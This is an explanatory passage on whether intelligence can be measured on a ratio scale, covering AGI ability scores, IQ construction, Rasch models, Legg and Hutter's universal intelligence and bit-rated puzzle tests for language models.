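Researchers could estimate how much weight to give knowledge and reasoning in a particular task by varying each and recording how a system's results change. Knowledge would get nearly all the weight in a pub quiz and almost none in a logic puzzle that states every relevant fact. A doctor making a diagnosis needs both, and a doctor who could name 10,000 times as many diseases might do no better if she reasoned half as well from the symptoms. These experiments can't determine how much each task should count toward intelligence in general, so somebody would still have to decide that.

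The philosopher Rudolf Carnap found a similar situation with the word "probability". Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, recounts how Carnap sorted the rival definitions into two concepts: how strongly evidence supports a claim, and how often something happens in the long run. Both are useful, but Carnap thought that no broader concept covered them, and nobody averages them into a single measure of probability.

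Chen is more hopeful about intelligence and proposes one definition for people and machines, which combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions. But a weather forecaster may predict well and make no use of the forecasts, while a lucky farmer may benefit from poor ones. To say which of them is more intelligent, and by how much, Chen would also need to decide how much weight to give each ability.

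### "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent recent attempt to score the parts of intelligence separately and then add them. It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which developed from Cattell's distinction and divides human ability into broad abilities and many narrower ones. It scores ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people.

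| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's separate scores are informative. It knew nearly everything on the knowledge test but couldn't summarize the end of a novel that a user had shown it the day before. It solved the deduction problems but failed a card-sorting task in which the player must infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

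The totals are harder to interpret. GPT-5's total is 2.1 times GPT-4's, but GPT-5 scored the same as GPT-4 for speed, 1.1 times as high for knowledge and 2.5 times as high for mathematics. The reasoning scores have no ratio because GPT-4 scored zero.

The total also depends on how the list divides and weights abilities. Long-term memory gets 20 points because storing and retrieving count separately. If they counted as one of nine equally weighted abilities, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to 61 per cent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory, but its index gives half the weight to sensing and moving, which Hendrycks and colleagues largely leave out. A language model without a body could score at most 50 per cent on that index, however well it reasoned.

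Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 per cent for speed and zero for storing memories gets 9 points from the pair, the same as one that scores 90 per cent for knowledge and zero for speed. Reynolds thinks a system that cannot retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence, while a slow one does not. Hendrycks and colleagues largely anticipated this objection. They describe their weights as one choice among many, warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent could still have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower, but their total is a sum, so a system that completely lacks one of the ten abilities can still score 90 per cent.

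In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) tried to make the total depend more on the weakest abilities by combining the ten scores with different means. GPT-5's original total was 58, but its geometric mean was 16 and its harmonic mean was 0. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero for storing memories with a tiny positive number. If he had chosen a number a thousand times smaller, the geometric mean would have been 8.

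He also imagined a successor that scored 30 per cent for storing memories and was otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55, so the amount of progress depends on which mean one uses.

Fourati's solution is to average the results over a range of means, from harmonic to arithmetic, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 per cent and GPT-4 a score of 7 per cent. He points out that GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on a difficult set of reasoning puzzles, much closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved is not a percentage of human ability. He also chose the range of means, and leaving out the stricter ones would raise the score.

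Adding the scores is also difficult because a strength in one ability can hide a weakness in another, as with the child and the multiplication table. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers use strengths this way. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a long transcript each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. A user may not notice the weakness until the task takes weeks or the search tool fails. The ten scores therefore depend on one another, and the total changes if an examiner allows a search engine or a long transcript.

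GPT-5 is no longer among the leading models, but its scores are still used. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its figures from the 2025 table. It reduces the ten abilities to two dimensions, leaving out vision and hearing, and doesn't merge those dimensions into one.

Even if everyone accepted the ten abilities and their weights, the total could not support a claim of "thousands of times", because it stops at 100 per cent, the level of a highly proficient, well-educated person. Such a person and a machine that knew 10,000 times as much would both get 10 points for general knowledge.

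## Measuring intelligence by IQ

The scores in *A Definition of AGI* stop at 100 per cent, but IQ has no formal upper limit. Anyone can write down an IQ of 1,000, and Ashby once wrote down an IQ of a million. Whether such a score could describe anything depends on how psychologists calculate IQ, which they have done in two different ways.

### From a ratio of ages to a place in the crowd

The Q in IQ stands for "quotient" because examiners originally calculated the score by dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. Mental age was the age at which the average child did equally well on the test. A ten-year-old who did as well as the average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. *The science of life*, an old popular guide to biology, calls this figure the "mental ratio" and shows how it varied among 2,000 schoolchildren.

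By this method, a five-year-old who does as well as the average ten-year-old has an IQ of 200. But she is twice as intelligent as the average five-year-old only if intelligence starts at zero at birth and grows by the same amount every year. It doesn't grow that way, since adults do not get better at the tests every year. To reach an IQ of 200, a 40-year-old man would have to do as well as the average 80-year-old, who probably does worse on the tests than he does.

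In *The Mental Age Concept*, L. L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, called the concept of mental age a failure. He described two definitions in use. A score's mental age could be the age at which people average that score, or the average age of the people who get it. If 15-year-olds average 50 points, a score of 50 gives a mental age of 15 by the first definition. But many adults also score 50, so the mental age by the second definition might be 35.

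Modern tests drop mental age and compare each person with a sample of people about the same age. The calculation uses the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If the average is 40 right answers and the standard deviation is 8, someone with 52 right answers is 1.5 standard deviations above average. Psychologists multiply 1.5 by 15 and add 100, which gives an IQ of 122.5.

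IQ compares people with others of the same age, so a woman of 75 and a woman of 25 can both have an IQ of 100 even if the younger one solved more puzzles. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), which tested both age groups, includes a warning that its IQ figures show standing among peers, not absolute performance.

A modern IQ score expresses a person's rank within a sample. According to Jensen's *Clocking the Mind* (2006), test designers often produce the final scores by calculating what percentage of the sample each person beat, then looking up the corresponding score on a bell curve. Someone who beat 84 per cent of the sample gets 115, and someone who beat 97.7 per cent gets 130. The top scorer would get the same IQ whether she solved one more puzzle than the runner-up or ten more.

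Designers also choose questions that make the scores form a bell curve. The psychologist Arthur Jensen thought this reasonable because height and brain weight roughly follow such a curve, and any trait shaped by many small influences should too. If intelligence follows a bell curve, the difference in intelligence between scores of 100 and 115 is as large as the difference between 130 and 145. Jensen admitted that nobody has compelling proof that it does, but he thought this didn't matter for most uses of the tests, such as predicting who will finish college.

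Even if IQ points are equal steps, the number 100 is only a label for the average. Some psychologists use the T scale, on which the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. Someone two standard deviations above average and someone two below have IQs of 130 and 70, a ratio of 1.86, but T scores of 70 and 30, a ratio of 2.33. An IQ of zero is the score 6.67 standard deviations below the average, as far below it as an IQ of 200 is above, and doesn't mean having no intelligence.

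### An IQ of 1,000

The table extends the bell curve upwards to show how rare each score would be.

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People who would score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 1,000 | 60 | 1 in 10⁷⁸⁴ |
| 100,000 | 6,660 | 1 in a number with over nine million digits |

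With about eight billion people alive, the highest IQ in the world should be about 195. A sample of 2,000 people would contain only about three above 145, so even scores in the 150s depend on extrapolating the normal curve beyond most of the data. An IQ of 1,000 has no possible comparison group, because the group would need far more people than there are atoms in the observable universe. The same problem applies to the IQ of 10,000 that Masayoshi Son forecast in 2017 for computers.

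Nobody has a way to measure intelligence without comparing people with one another, so 15 IQ points can't be treated as a fixed amount of intelligence, with an IQ of 1,000 being sixty of those amounts above the average. Height can be measured without such comparisons. If men average 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, a giraffe 5.25 metres tall is 50 standard deviations above the average man and has a "height quotient" of 850. That number makes sense because a tape measure works on giraffes too, but it is still not a multiplier, since the giraffe is three times as tall as the man, not eight and a half times.

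In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined learning that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455. He thought we would still have no idea what it could do. It might not even have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult if it consisted of special-purpose programs that solve test questions and do little else. An IQ of 130 is informative about a person because psychologists have followed many people with that score through school and work, but they have no such record for a score of 6,455.

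In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued more broadly that intelligence has no meaning without a frame of reference, a particular domain of thought and action. A number alone lacks the frame that an IQ test provides, which is the kinds of problem that one society sets its members.

His objection seems right about IQ and about any multiplier without a stated domain. It is weaker against Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which compares the machine with the best human in one activity at a time, so each comparison has its own frame of reference.

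### The search for a zero

Thurstone thought he could find the zero that IQ lacks. In *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* (1925), he had already worked out how to put children of different ages on one scale. He assumed that intelligence follows a bell curve at each age and placed each test question on that curve by the share of children who answered it correctly. A question that half of the eight-year-olds answer correctly is at their average, and one that only 16 per cent answer correctly is one standard deviation above it. Because nine-year-olds take some of the same questions, their average and spread can be placed on the same scale.

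The average and the spread of test scores both grew with age. In *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement*, Thurstone (1928) therefore extrapolated both trends back to the point where the spread would be zero and everyone would be equal. He took this point, which fell a little before birth, to be zero intelligence.

With a zero point on his scale, Thurstone could calculate ratios. According to Jensen, Thurstone calculated that a newborn has about a tenth of the intelligence of a ten-year-old, and a ten-year-old has about two-thirds of the intelligence of a 20-year-old. A 20-year-old is therefore about 15 times as intelligent as a newborn. If this scale is sound, "twice as intelligent" has a meaning, but "thousands of times" becomes much harder to believe, because all mental growth from birth to age 20 amounts to a factor of 15.

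Jensen doubted two of the assumptions behind the scale, that its steps are equal across all the ages psychologists can test and that the tests measure the same single trait throughout. A toddler's test has little in common with a student's. The reasoning about zero also has a gap. A point where everyone is equal need not be a point where nobody has any intelligence, just as newly minted coins all weigh the same but don't weigh nothing.

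The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch approached the problem through the test questions. *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement* sets out the complaint his followers wanted to address, that a person's measured ability depended on which questions he got and whom he was compared with, and that the scales had "no zero point and no regular unit".

In Rasch's model, each person has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and dividing the ability by the difficulty gives the odds of a right answer. Someone with an ability of 6 has odds of three to one on a question of difficulty 2, or a 75 per cent chance of answering correctly. Someone with an ability of 12 has odds of six to one on the same question, or 86 per cent. If the model fits, a person who is twice as able has twice the odds on every question, and this comparison does not depend on how the rest of the population scores.

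This is the best case in psychology for a meaningful "twice". It has the same ambiguity as chess ratings, though, because psychologists usually work with the logarithm of ability, which turns ratios into differences. Jensen regarded the logarithmic version as an interval scale at best, with an arbitrary zero. Even if ratios are used, a large one can describe a small improvement. A bookkeeper who gets 99 sums right for every one she gets wrong has odds of 99 to one. A calculator that makes one mistake in a hundred million sums is about a million times as able by this measure, but it gets only about one more sum right in every hundred.

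Rasch's ratios also require the same questions to be hard for everybody. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, 2026) fitted a closely related statistical model to six versions of Google's Gemini, using 428 questions. They estimated that the odds of a right answer were about 52 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which by Rasch's reasoning makes Gemini 3.1 Pro about 52 times as able.

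But the gain varied widely between tasks. On algebra puzzles drawn as pictures of balanced scales, right answers rose from 12 to 38 out of 39, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 86. On a task of spotting what was missing from a picture, right answers rose from 26 to 39 out of 49 and the odds a little more than tripled, so a single multiplier of 52 describes neither change well.

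Jensen's own solution was to measure time, which has a true zero. In *The theory of intelligence and its measurement*, Jensen (2011) describes a task in which a person watches a panel of one to eight lights and reacts when one comes on. His apparatus timed the decision separately from the hand movement. People with higher IQs tended to decide faster, but they did not move their hands faster.

Reaction times let psychologists answer questions that IQ can't. For example, Jensen concluded that people differ more from one another as tasks become more complex. To establish that, he had to compare the spread of results on an easy task with the spread on a hard one, which requires equal units and a true zero, which IQ lacks. However, laboratories used such different equipment and procedures that their reaction-time results were not directly comparable.

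A person who reacts in 300 milliseconds is twice as fast as one who takes 600, but that does not make her twice as intelligent. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary in children, but that does not mean a child who doubles in height will know twice as many words. In machines, reaction speed doesn't indicate intelligence at all. A light sensor wired to a switch can do only one thing, yet it can respond in three millionths of a second, 100,000 times as fast as the quicker person.

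### Giving the tests to machines

*Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence* (Liu and Shi, 2015) was an early attempt to put people and machines on one scale. It tested 50 search engines and 150 people aged 6, 12 and 18. The 15 parts of the test ranged from general knowledge and arithmetic to spotting the odd one out and telling a story about a rainbow, a panda and a hunter. A search engine had to give the right answer in its first result within three minutes.

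Google scored highest among the machines, with a "general IQ" of 26.5. Six-year-olds scored 55.5, twelve-year-olds 84.5 and eighteen-year-olds 97. Unlike standard IQ scores, which compare a person with a population, these were percentages weighted by 20 experts. The experts gave 60 per cent of the weight to the five parts of the test on making and discovering things, where every search engine scored zero. Google beat the six-year-olds at general knowledge, translation and arithmetic.

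Using the experts' weights, a six-year-old was rated 2.1 times as intelligent as Google. If all 15 parts had counted equally, the figure would have been 1.4. Because the scale ended at 100, no machine could have been rated more than about 3 per cent more intelligent than an eighteen-year-old.

Language models can attempt much more of a human IQ test. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used test of its kind, for leading models of 2024, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 141 for verbal comprehension and 150 for working memory, which would each put a person in the top 1 per cent, but only 58 for reasoning about pictures, which would put a person in the bottom 1 per cent.

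The working-memory score of 150 was the highest possible on the test. The test's longest lists have eight or nine items, so the researchers wrote new questions with lists of up to 1,600. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all of them correctly. But the list was still in the text that the model was processing when it chose its answer, so questions that test memory in a person tested something closer to careful comparison in the model. A person who kept the printed list in front of her could also manage very long ones, given enough patience. The result therefore doesn't show that the model's working memory is nearly 200 times a person's.

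The IQ scores that make the news come mostly from Tracking AI, a website that tests new models. It uses two tests. The public one, Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, gives people 25 minutes to solve 35 puzzles by choosing the shape that completes a pattern. Models that can process images get the original pictures, and the others get descriptions in words. According to the Croatian magazine Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), the site may ask a question up to ten times if a model refuses to answer.

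In April 2026, two models shared the top IQ score of 145 in a table printed in the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* One was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which earned that score working from pictures but came last, with 73, working from descriptions. Dividing IQs would therefore rate the same model as about twice as intelligent when it worked from pictures. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus did better with descriptions, scoring 130 from them and 82 from pictures.

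Models may also have seen a public test, or discussions of its answers, during training. The direct evidence of such memorization comes from tests other than IQ tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall questions and how they were scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a score the researchers specified.

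*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs of memorization on 72.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. When the researchers reworded questions, six leading models scored 7 percentage points lower on average, and nearly 20 points lower in law and in ethics.

To reduce this problem, Tracking AI keeps its second test unpublished. The Taiwanese news site ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 130. The models are therefore unlikely to have scored so high by memorizing answers. The best models can solve new puzzles of this kind better than almost anybody.

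It is much less clear what such a score implies about anything else. The puzzles can indicate a wide range of human abilities because those abilities tend to go together, but psychologists learned that by testing people, not machines. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving the same test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

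They propose a condition called measurement invariance, which psychologists already use to check whether a test works equally well for different groups of people. Two test-takers with the same amount of the measured trait should be equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the trait and g is the group.

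Researchers can test whether a questionnaire measures the same trait in models as in people by comparing how strongly each answer depends on that trait in the two groups. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality questionnaire, which failed this test. That doesn't prove that IQ tests fail too, but GPT-4o's scores of 141 and 58 make it hard to believe that one ability explains a model's answers as it partly explains a person's.

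Sühr and colleagues want researchers to build tests for AI from scratch. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues took a step in that direction by giving Gemini 428 questions and scoring the results against other models instead of people. Such scores compare models only with each other, so they can't show how far any model is ahead of humans. They also go out of date quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got full marks on all four memory tests, and the researchers already expect to need harder questions and a new comparison group.

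## Mathematical definitions that cover humans and machines

Neither IQ nor Gemini's newest scores can measure the gap in intelligence between a machine and a person, and Chen complains that nobody can clearly explain how wide it is. A few researchers have looked for a definition of intelligence that needs no comparison group and applies equally to a person, a dog or a program.

### Universal intelligence

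The best-known attempt is Legg and Hutter's formula in *Universal Intelligence*. It turns their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a number. They describe every test as an exchange in which an agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

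The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which may be a program or a person pressing keys.
- μ (mu) is one environment. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for all the environments that a computer can simulate and that never pay a total reward of more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the reference machine.
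- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter limited the total reward in each environment to 1 so that they didn't have to choose how many rounds to count. Suppose there is no limit, and one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another earns 0.2 per round for the first 80 rounds as it explores and then 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 points and the second 36, but after 1,000 rounds the first has 900 and the second 936. Which agent did better depends on when we stop counting. With the limit, the way each environment spreads its one point over time determines how much early and late rewards count.

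There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58, which an intelligent person would not predict. Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight.

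A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. In the first, pressing the left button always earns a reward. In the second, a press earns a reward only if it differs from the previous one. The third is chess. The description lengths and rewards are invented, and a real description of chess would need far more than ten bits.

| Environment | Bits | Weight | Chess computer | Simple learner | Person | Perfect agent |
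|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Alternating buttons pay | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.001** | **0.225** | **0.300** | **0.376** |

The person's score is 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/1,024, or about 0.300. The chess computer plays perfectly but scores only about 0.001, because chess has a weight of 1/1,024. Legg and Hutter intended this result. By their definition, Deep Blue, which could only play chess, is less intelligent than a very simple program that learns from its rewards.

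### A score with a ceiling

In the toy version, the perfect agent is only 1.25 times as intelligent as the person. Scores under the full definition also can't exceed 1, because the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1 and no environment gives a total reward above 1. Legg and Hutter identify the agent with the highest possible score as AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

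A machine can therefore be a thousand times as intelligent as a person only if the person scores less than a thousandth of what AIXI would. If the person scores a tenth as much as AIXI, nothing can be more than ten times as intelligent as that person. Legg and Hutter had no figure for humans. They expected humans to do well in extremely simple environments, but thought people might do less well in complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information.

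There may even be a limit to how far a machine can surpass something with no intelligence, such as a program that always takes the same action. Some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does. If one of them has a ten-bit description, the program scores at least 1/1,024. No score can exceed 1, so no machine can be more than 1,024 times as intelligent as the program.

Legg and Hutter chose not to use IQ partly because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. But their own score also has an upper limit, because it is a weighted total of successes and an agent cannot do better than succeed at everything.

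### Choosing a reference machine

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program for each environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest, we would need to know what every shorter program does, but some programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were writing a definition, not a test. They point out that mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. A practical test could estimate the score from a sample of environments.

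That is a fair defence, but the choice of reference machine is a more serious problem because it can greatly change the weights. *Universal Intelligence* argues that the choice hardly matters, since any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by first running a translation program. Switching computers therefore adds at most the length of that program to each description. An extra 20 bits makes no real difference to the length of a million-bit description, but short descriptions have most of the total weight, and adding 20 bits to one of them divides its weight by about a million.

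Suppose we build a reference machine on which the one-digit program "0" means chess, and every other program is an ordinary program with a "1" in front. This machine can still run every program, but chess now has a weight of 1/2, and the two button environments have weights of 1/8 and 1/16. The chess computer's score rises to 0.5 and the person's falls to 0.25. The person was about 300 times as intelligent as the chess computer with the first reference machine and is half as intelligent with the second, although neither of them plays any differently.

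Nobody would choose this machine in good faith, and Legg and Hutter make their claim only for "reasonable" machines. But justifying a multiplier such as "thousands of times" also requires a reason to choose one reasonable machine over another.

The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo makes a different objection, that simple and uninteresting environments dominate the total. He also argues that "optimal" means rather little under such a definition, citing a 2015 paper by Jan Leike and Hutter himself on badly chosen reference machines.

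### Giving people and a program the same exercises

ANYNT, a Spanish research project, tried to turn these ideas into a test for both people and machines. In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave the same exercises to people and to Q-learning, a standard program that learns from rewards which action to prefer in each situation.

Insa Cabrera wanted to examine the test itself by checking whether the difference between the two sets of scores matched the expected difference in intelligence. Based on the results, he proposed changes to the prototypes, such as better adapting the complexity of the exercises and including social behaviour. He regarded a truly universal test as a future goal.

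This is a sensible way to check a test, but it relies on knowing the answer beforehand, as does choosing which neurons to count in an elephant. If a test gave a machine a thousand times the human score, we could not tell whether the machine was that intelligent or the test was faulty.

### Puzzles with a difficulty in bits

Hernández-Orallo, who supervised Insa Cabrera's thesis, had been working on another approach since the 1990s. He published a new version in *Artificiality's First Exam* in October 2026. He gives each puzzle a difficulty and measures how difficult a puzzle the test-taker can solve, instead of adding up rewards. In principle this scale has no ceiling, because there can always be a harder puzzle.

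His measure of difficulty comes from the mathematician Leonid Levin, who in 1973 described a way to search for a program that solves a problem, provided that we can recognise a solution. The search runs all possible programs in turns and gives the shorter ones more time. If the right program is *l* bits long and runs for *t* steps, the search finds it in at most about 2^*l* × *t* steps. The base-2 logarithm of that number is *l* + log₂ *t*. A problem's Levin complexity is the smallest value of *l* + log₂ *t* among the programs that solve it, and each extra bit doubles the maximum length of the search. For example, if that smallest value comes from a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps, the difficulty is 20 + 10, or 30 bits, and the search takes at most about a billion steps.

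Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used this measure in 1998 for the C-test, which asked people to continue series of letters. Short programs on a very simple imaginary computer generated the series. The test used only series with one reasonable continuation. The series a, b, b, c, c would not qualify, because two about equally short rules continue it differently. The next letter is c if a appears once, b twice and c three times, but d if every letter after a appears twice.

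The new test replaces the imaginary computer with a small language model, which allows puzzles to draw on ordinary knowledge. One of them begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. Hernández-Orallo's system produced it and rated its difficulty as follows:

1. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash invented a rule: take the months in order, spell each one backwards, keep the first three letters and add the month's place in the list.
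2. The same model, without access to its earlier work, followed the rule several times and got the same sequence each time.
3. It then looked for rival rules that fit the first five terms but continue differently, such as repeating those five terms for ever. Stating any of the rivals took at least 31 bits more than stating the intended rule, and the test requires a margin of about 21.
4. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, tried to continue the sequence. Without a hint it failed, and with the hint "nth month" it got only four of the next 20 terms right. With "Month names reversed" it got all 20.
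5. That hint cost 39.5 bits. The small model wrote 1,792 tokens to reach the answer, and the logarithm of 1,792 is 10.8, so the puzzle has a difficulty of 50.3 bits.

A hint's size in bits depends on the probability the small model assigns to each of its words. A word with a probability of one in eight adds three bits, and a less likely word adds more.

Qwen3-14B could not solve this puzzle alone, but it could confirm that the hint leads to the answer. This ability to check hints lets a weak model rate puzzles for much stronger ones. The rating may be too high, though, because there may be a hint using fewer bits that nobody tried. For example, "Months reversed" would have used 38 bits and might well have worked.

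The tested models get no hints. They see the opening terms and have three attempts to get all of the next five right. The six strongest models continued the months correctly every time. The most common mistake was to repeat the same letters with new numbers, starting with yra6.

The system generated 151 puzzles. Of these, 107 had a rule that reliably gave the same sequence, and 71 of those had no serious rival rule. Qwen3-14B could certify 51 of the 71 by reaching the answer with or without a hint. Twelve language models took the test, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average they were right 82 per cent of the time on puzzles below 50 bits, 45 per cent between 100 and 150 bits, and 10 per cent above 190. None solved a 303-bit puzzle that pairs the colours of snooker balls with numbers that take six steps to work out, although nearly all continued the colours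 correctly.

The ratings therefore predict quite well how hard puzzles are for models, even though they don't use the models' results. There are some errors, such as a puzzle in which the models continued "Mary had a little lamb" with the rest of the nursery rhyme, arguably a better answer than the official one. Without three such puzzles, the ratings would have predicted the results even better.

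### 1.8 times or seven billion trillion times

Hernández-Orallo measures a model's ability by fitting a curve that shows how its success rate falls as puzzles get harder. The ability score is the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. This is about 159.5 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 87 bits for Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model from Anthropic.

Dividing 159.5 bits by 87 makes GPT-5.6 Sol 1.8 times as intelligent. But the bits are logarithms of search effort, so the difference of 72.5 bits means Levin's search would need 2^72.5, or nearly seven billion trillion, times as many steps for the harder puzzle. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with three of the other models by the ratio of bits and by the ratio of search steps.

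| Model | Ability in bits | GPT-5.6 Sol's multiplier in bits | Its multiplier in search effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 143.5 | 1.1 | 65,536 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 1.8 | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.5 | 17 | 10⁴⁵ |

The multipliers in search effort are hard to accept as measures of intelligence. On the 71 puzzles without a serious rival, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 59 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 57 per cent, yet the multiplier makes Sol more than 65,000 times as intelligent. The multipliers also depend heavily on how the curve is fitted, because other reasonable methods change a model's estimated ability by up to 6 bits. That hardly affects a ratio of 1.8 but can change a multiplier by a factor of 64.

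Search effort measures how many steps Levin's search would take, but the models don't solve puzzles that way. GPT-5.6 Sol could write at most 16,000 tokens for each answer and Claude Haiku 4.5 at most 8,000, so the better model did not do anywhere near seven billion trillion times as much work.

The check on whether the scale is a ratio scale also supports measuring ability in bits. Hernández-Orallo rated the puzzles again with two other small models and compared the resulting abilities. With Phi-4, the two models in the main example have abilities of 151.5 and 78 bits, a ratio of 1.9. With Qwen3-8B, which is weaker and needs longer hints, they have abilities of 238.5 and 120.5 bits, a ratio of 2.0. The ratio in bits therefore changes little, while the ratio in search effort rises from 2^72.5 to 2^118, a factor of about 50 trillion. We should expect this if changing the small model only changes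 the unit, because a change of unit leaves the ratio in bits the same but changes the difference in bits, which determines the ratio in search effort.

The different ratings should then also share a zero. To check this, Hernández-Orallo fitted a straight line to the twelve abilities for each pair of small models. The lines missed zero by 7, 1 and 3 bits, which could be due to chance. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because two of the twelve models were so weak that they scored near zero with any ratings, which helps pull the lines towards zero. Without those two models, the result is less certain. The figure of 238.5 bits is also an extrapolation, because the hardest puzzle that Qwen3-8B could certify had only 190 bits.

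If bits are the better measure, "a thousand times more intelligent" is a very strong claim. A machine a thousand times as intelligent as Claude Haiku 4.5 would have to solve half of all puzzles at 87,000 bits. Qwen3-14B typically needs about 1.6 bits per character of a description, so the hint for such a puzzle would be about 9,000 words long. The hardest puzzle in the present test has 380 bits, only 2.4 times GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. If we measured intelligence by search effort instead, a machine would need only ten more bits than Claude Haiku 4.5 to be a thousand times as intelligent. Levin's search would gain the same ten bits by running on a computer a thousand times as fast.

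### What zero bits means

The ratio in bits is only as meaningful as the scale's zero point, which here depends on what the small model, Qwen3-14B, can already do. A puzzle needs no hint if the model can continue the sequence unaided, as it can for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and for a list of chemical symbols that begins na, mg, al, si. The remaining difficulty comes from running time and is 9 bits for counting and 8 for the chemical symbols, so counting from one is slightly harder on this scale than reciting part of the periodic table.

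The scale also mixes knowledge with reasoning, so a model could move up it by learning more facts without reasoning any better. One puzzle cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. Several models understood the pattern but left out umami, so they went back to sweet after four tastes. Another puzzle is rated at 237 bits of difficulty largely because its description spells out lists, including the three little pigs' building materials. The six strongest models got it right 78 per cent of the time. Hernández-Orallo includes knowledge on purpose, whereas Chollet's definition counts prior knowledge against the test-taker.

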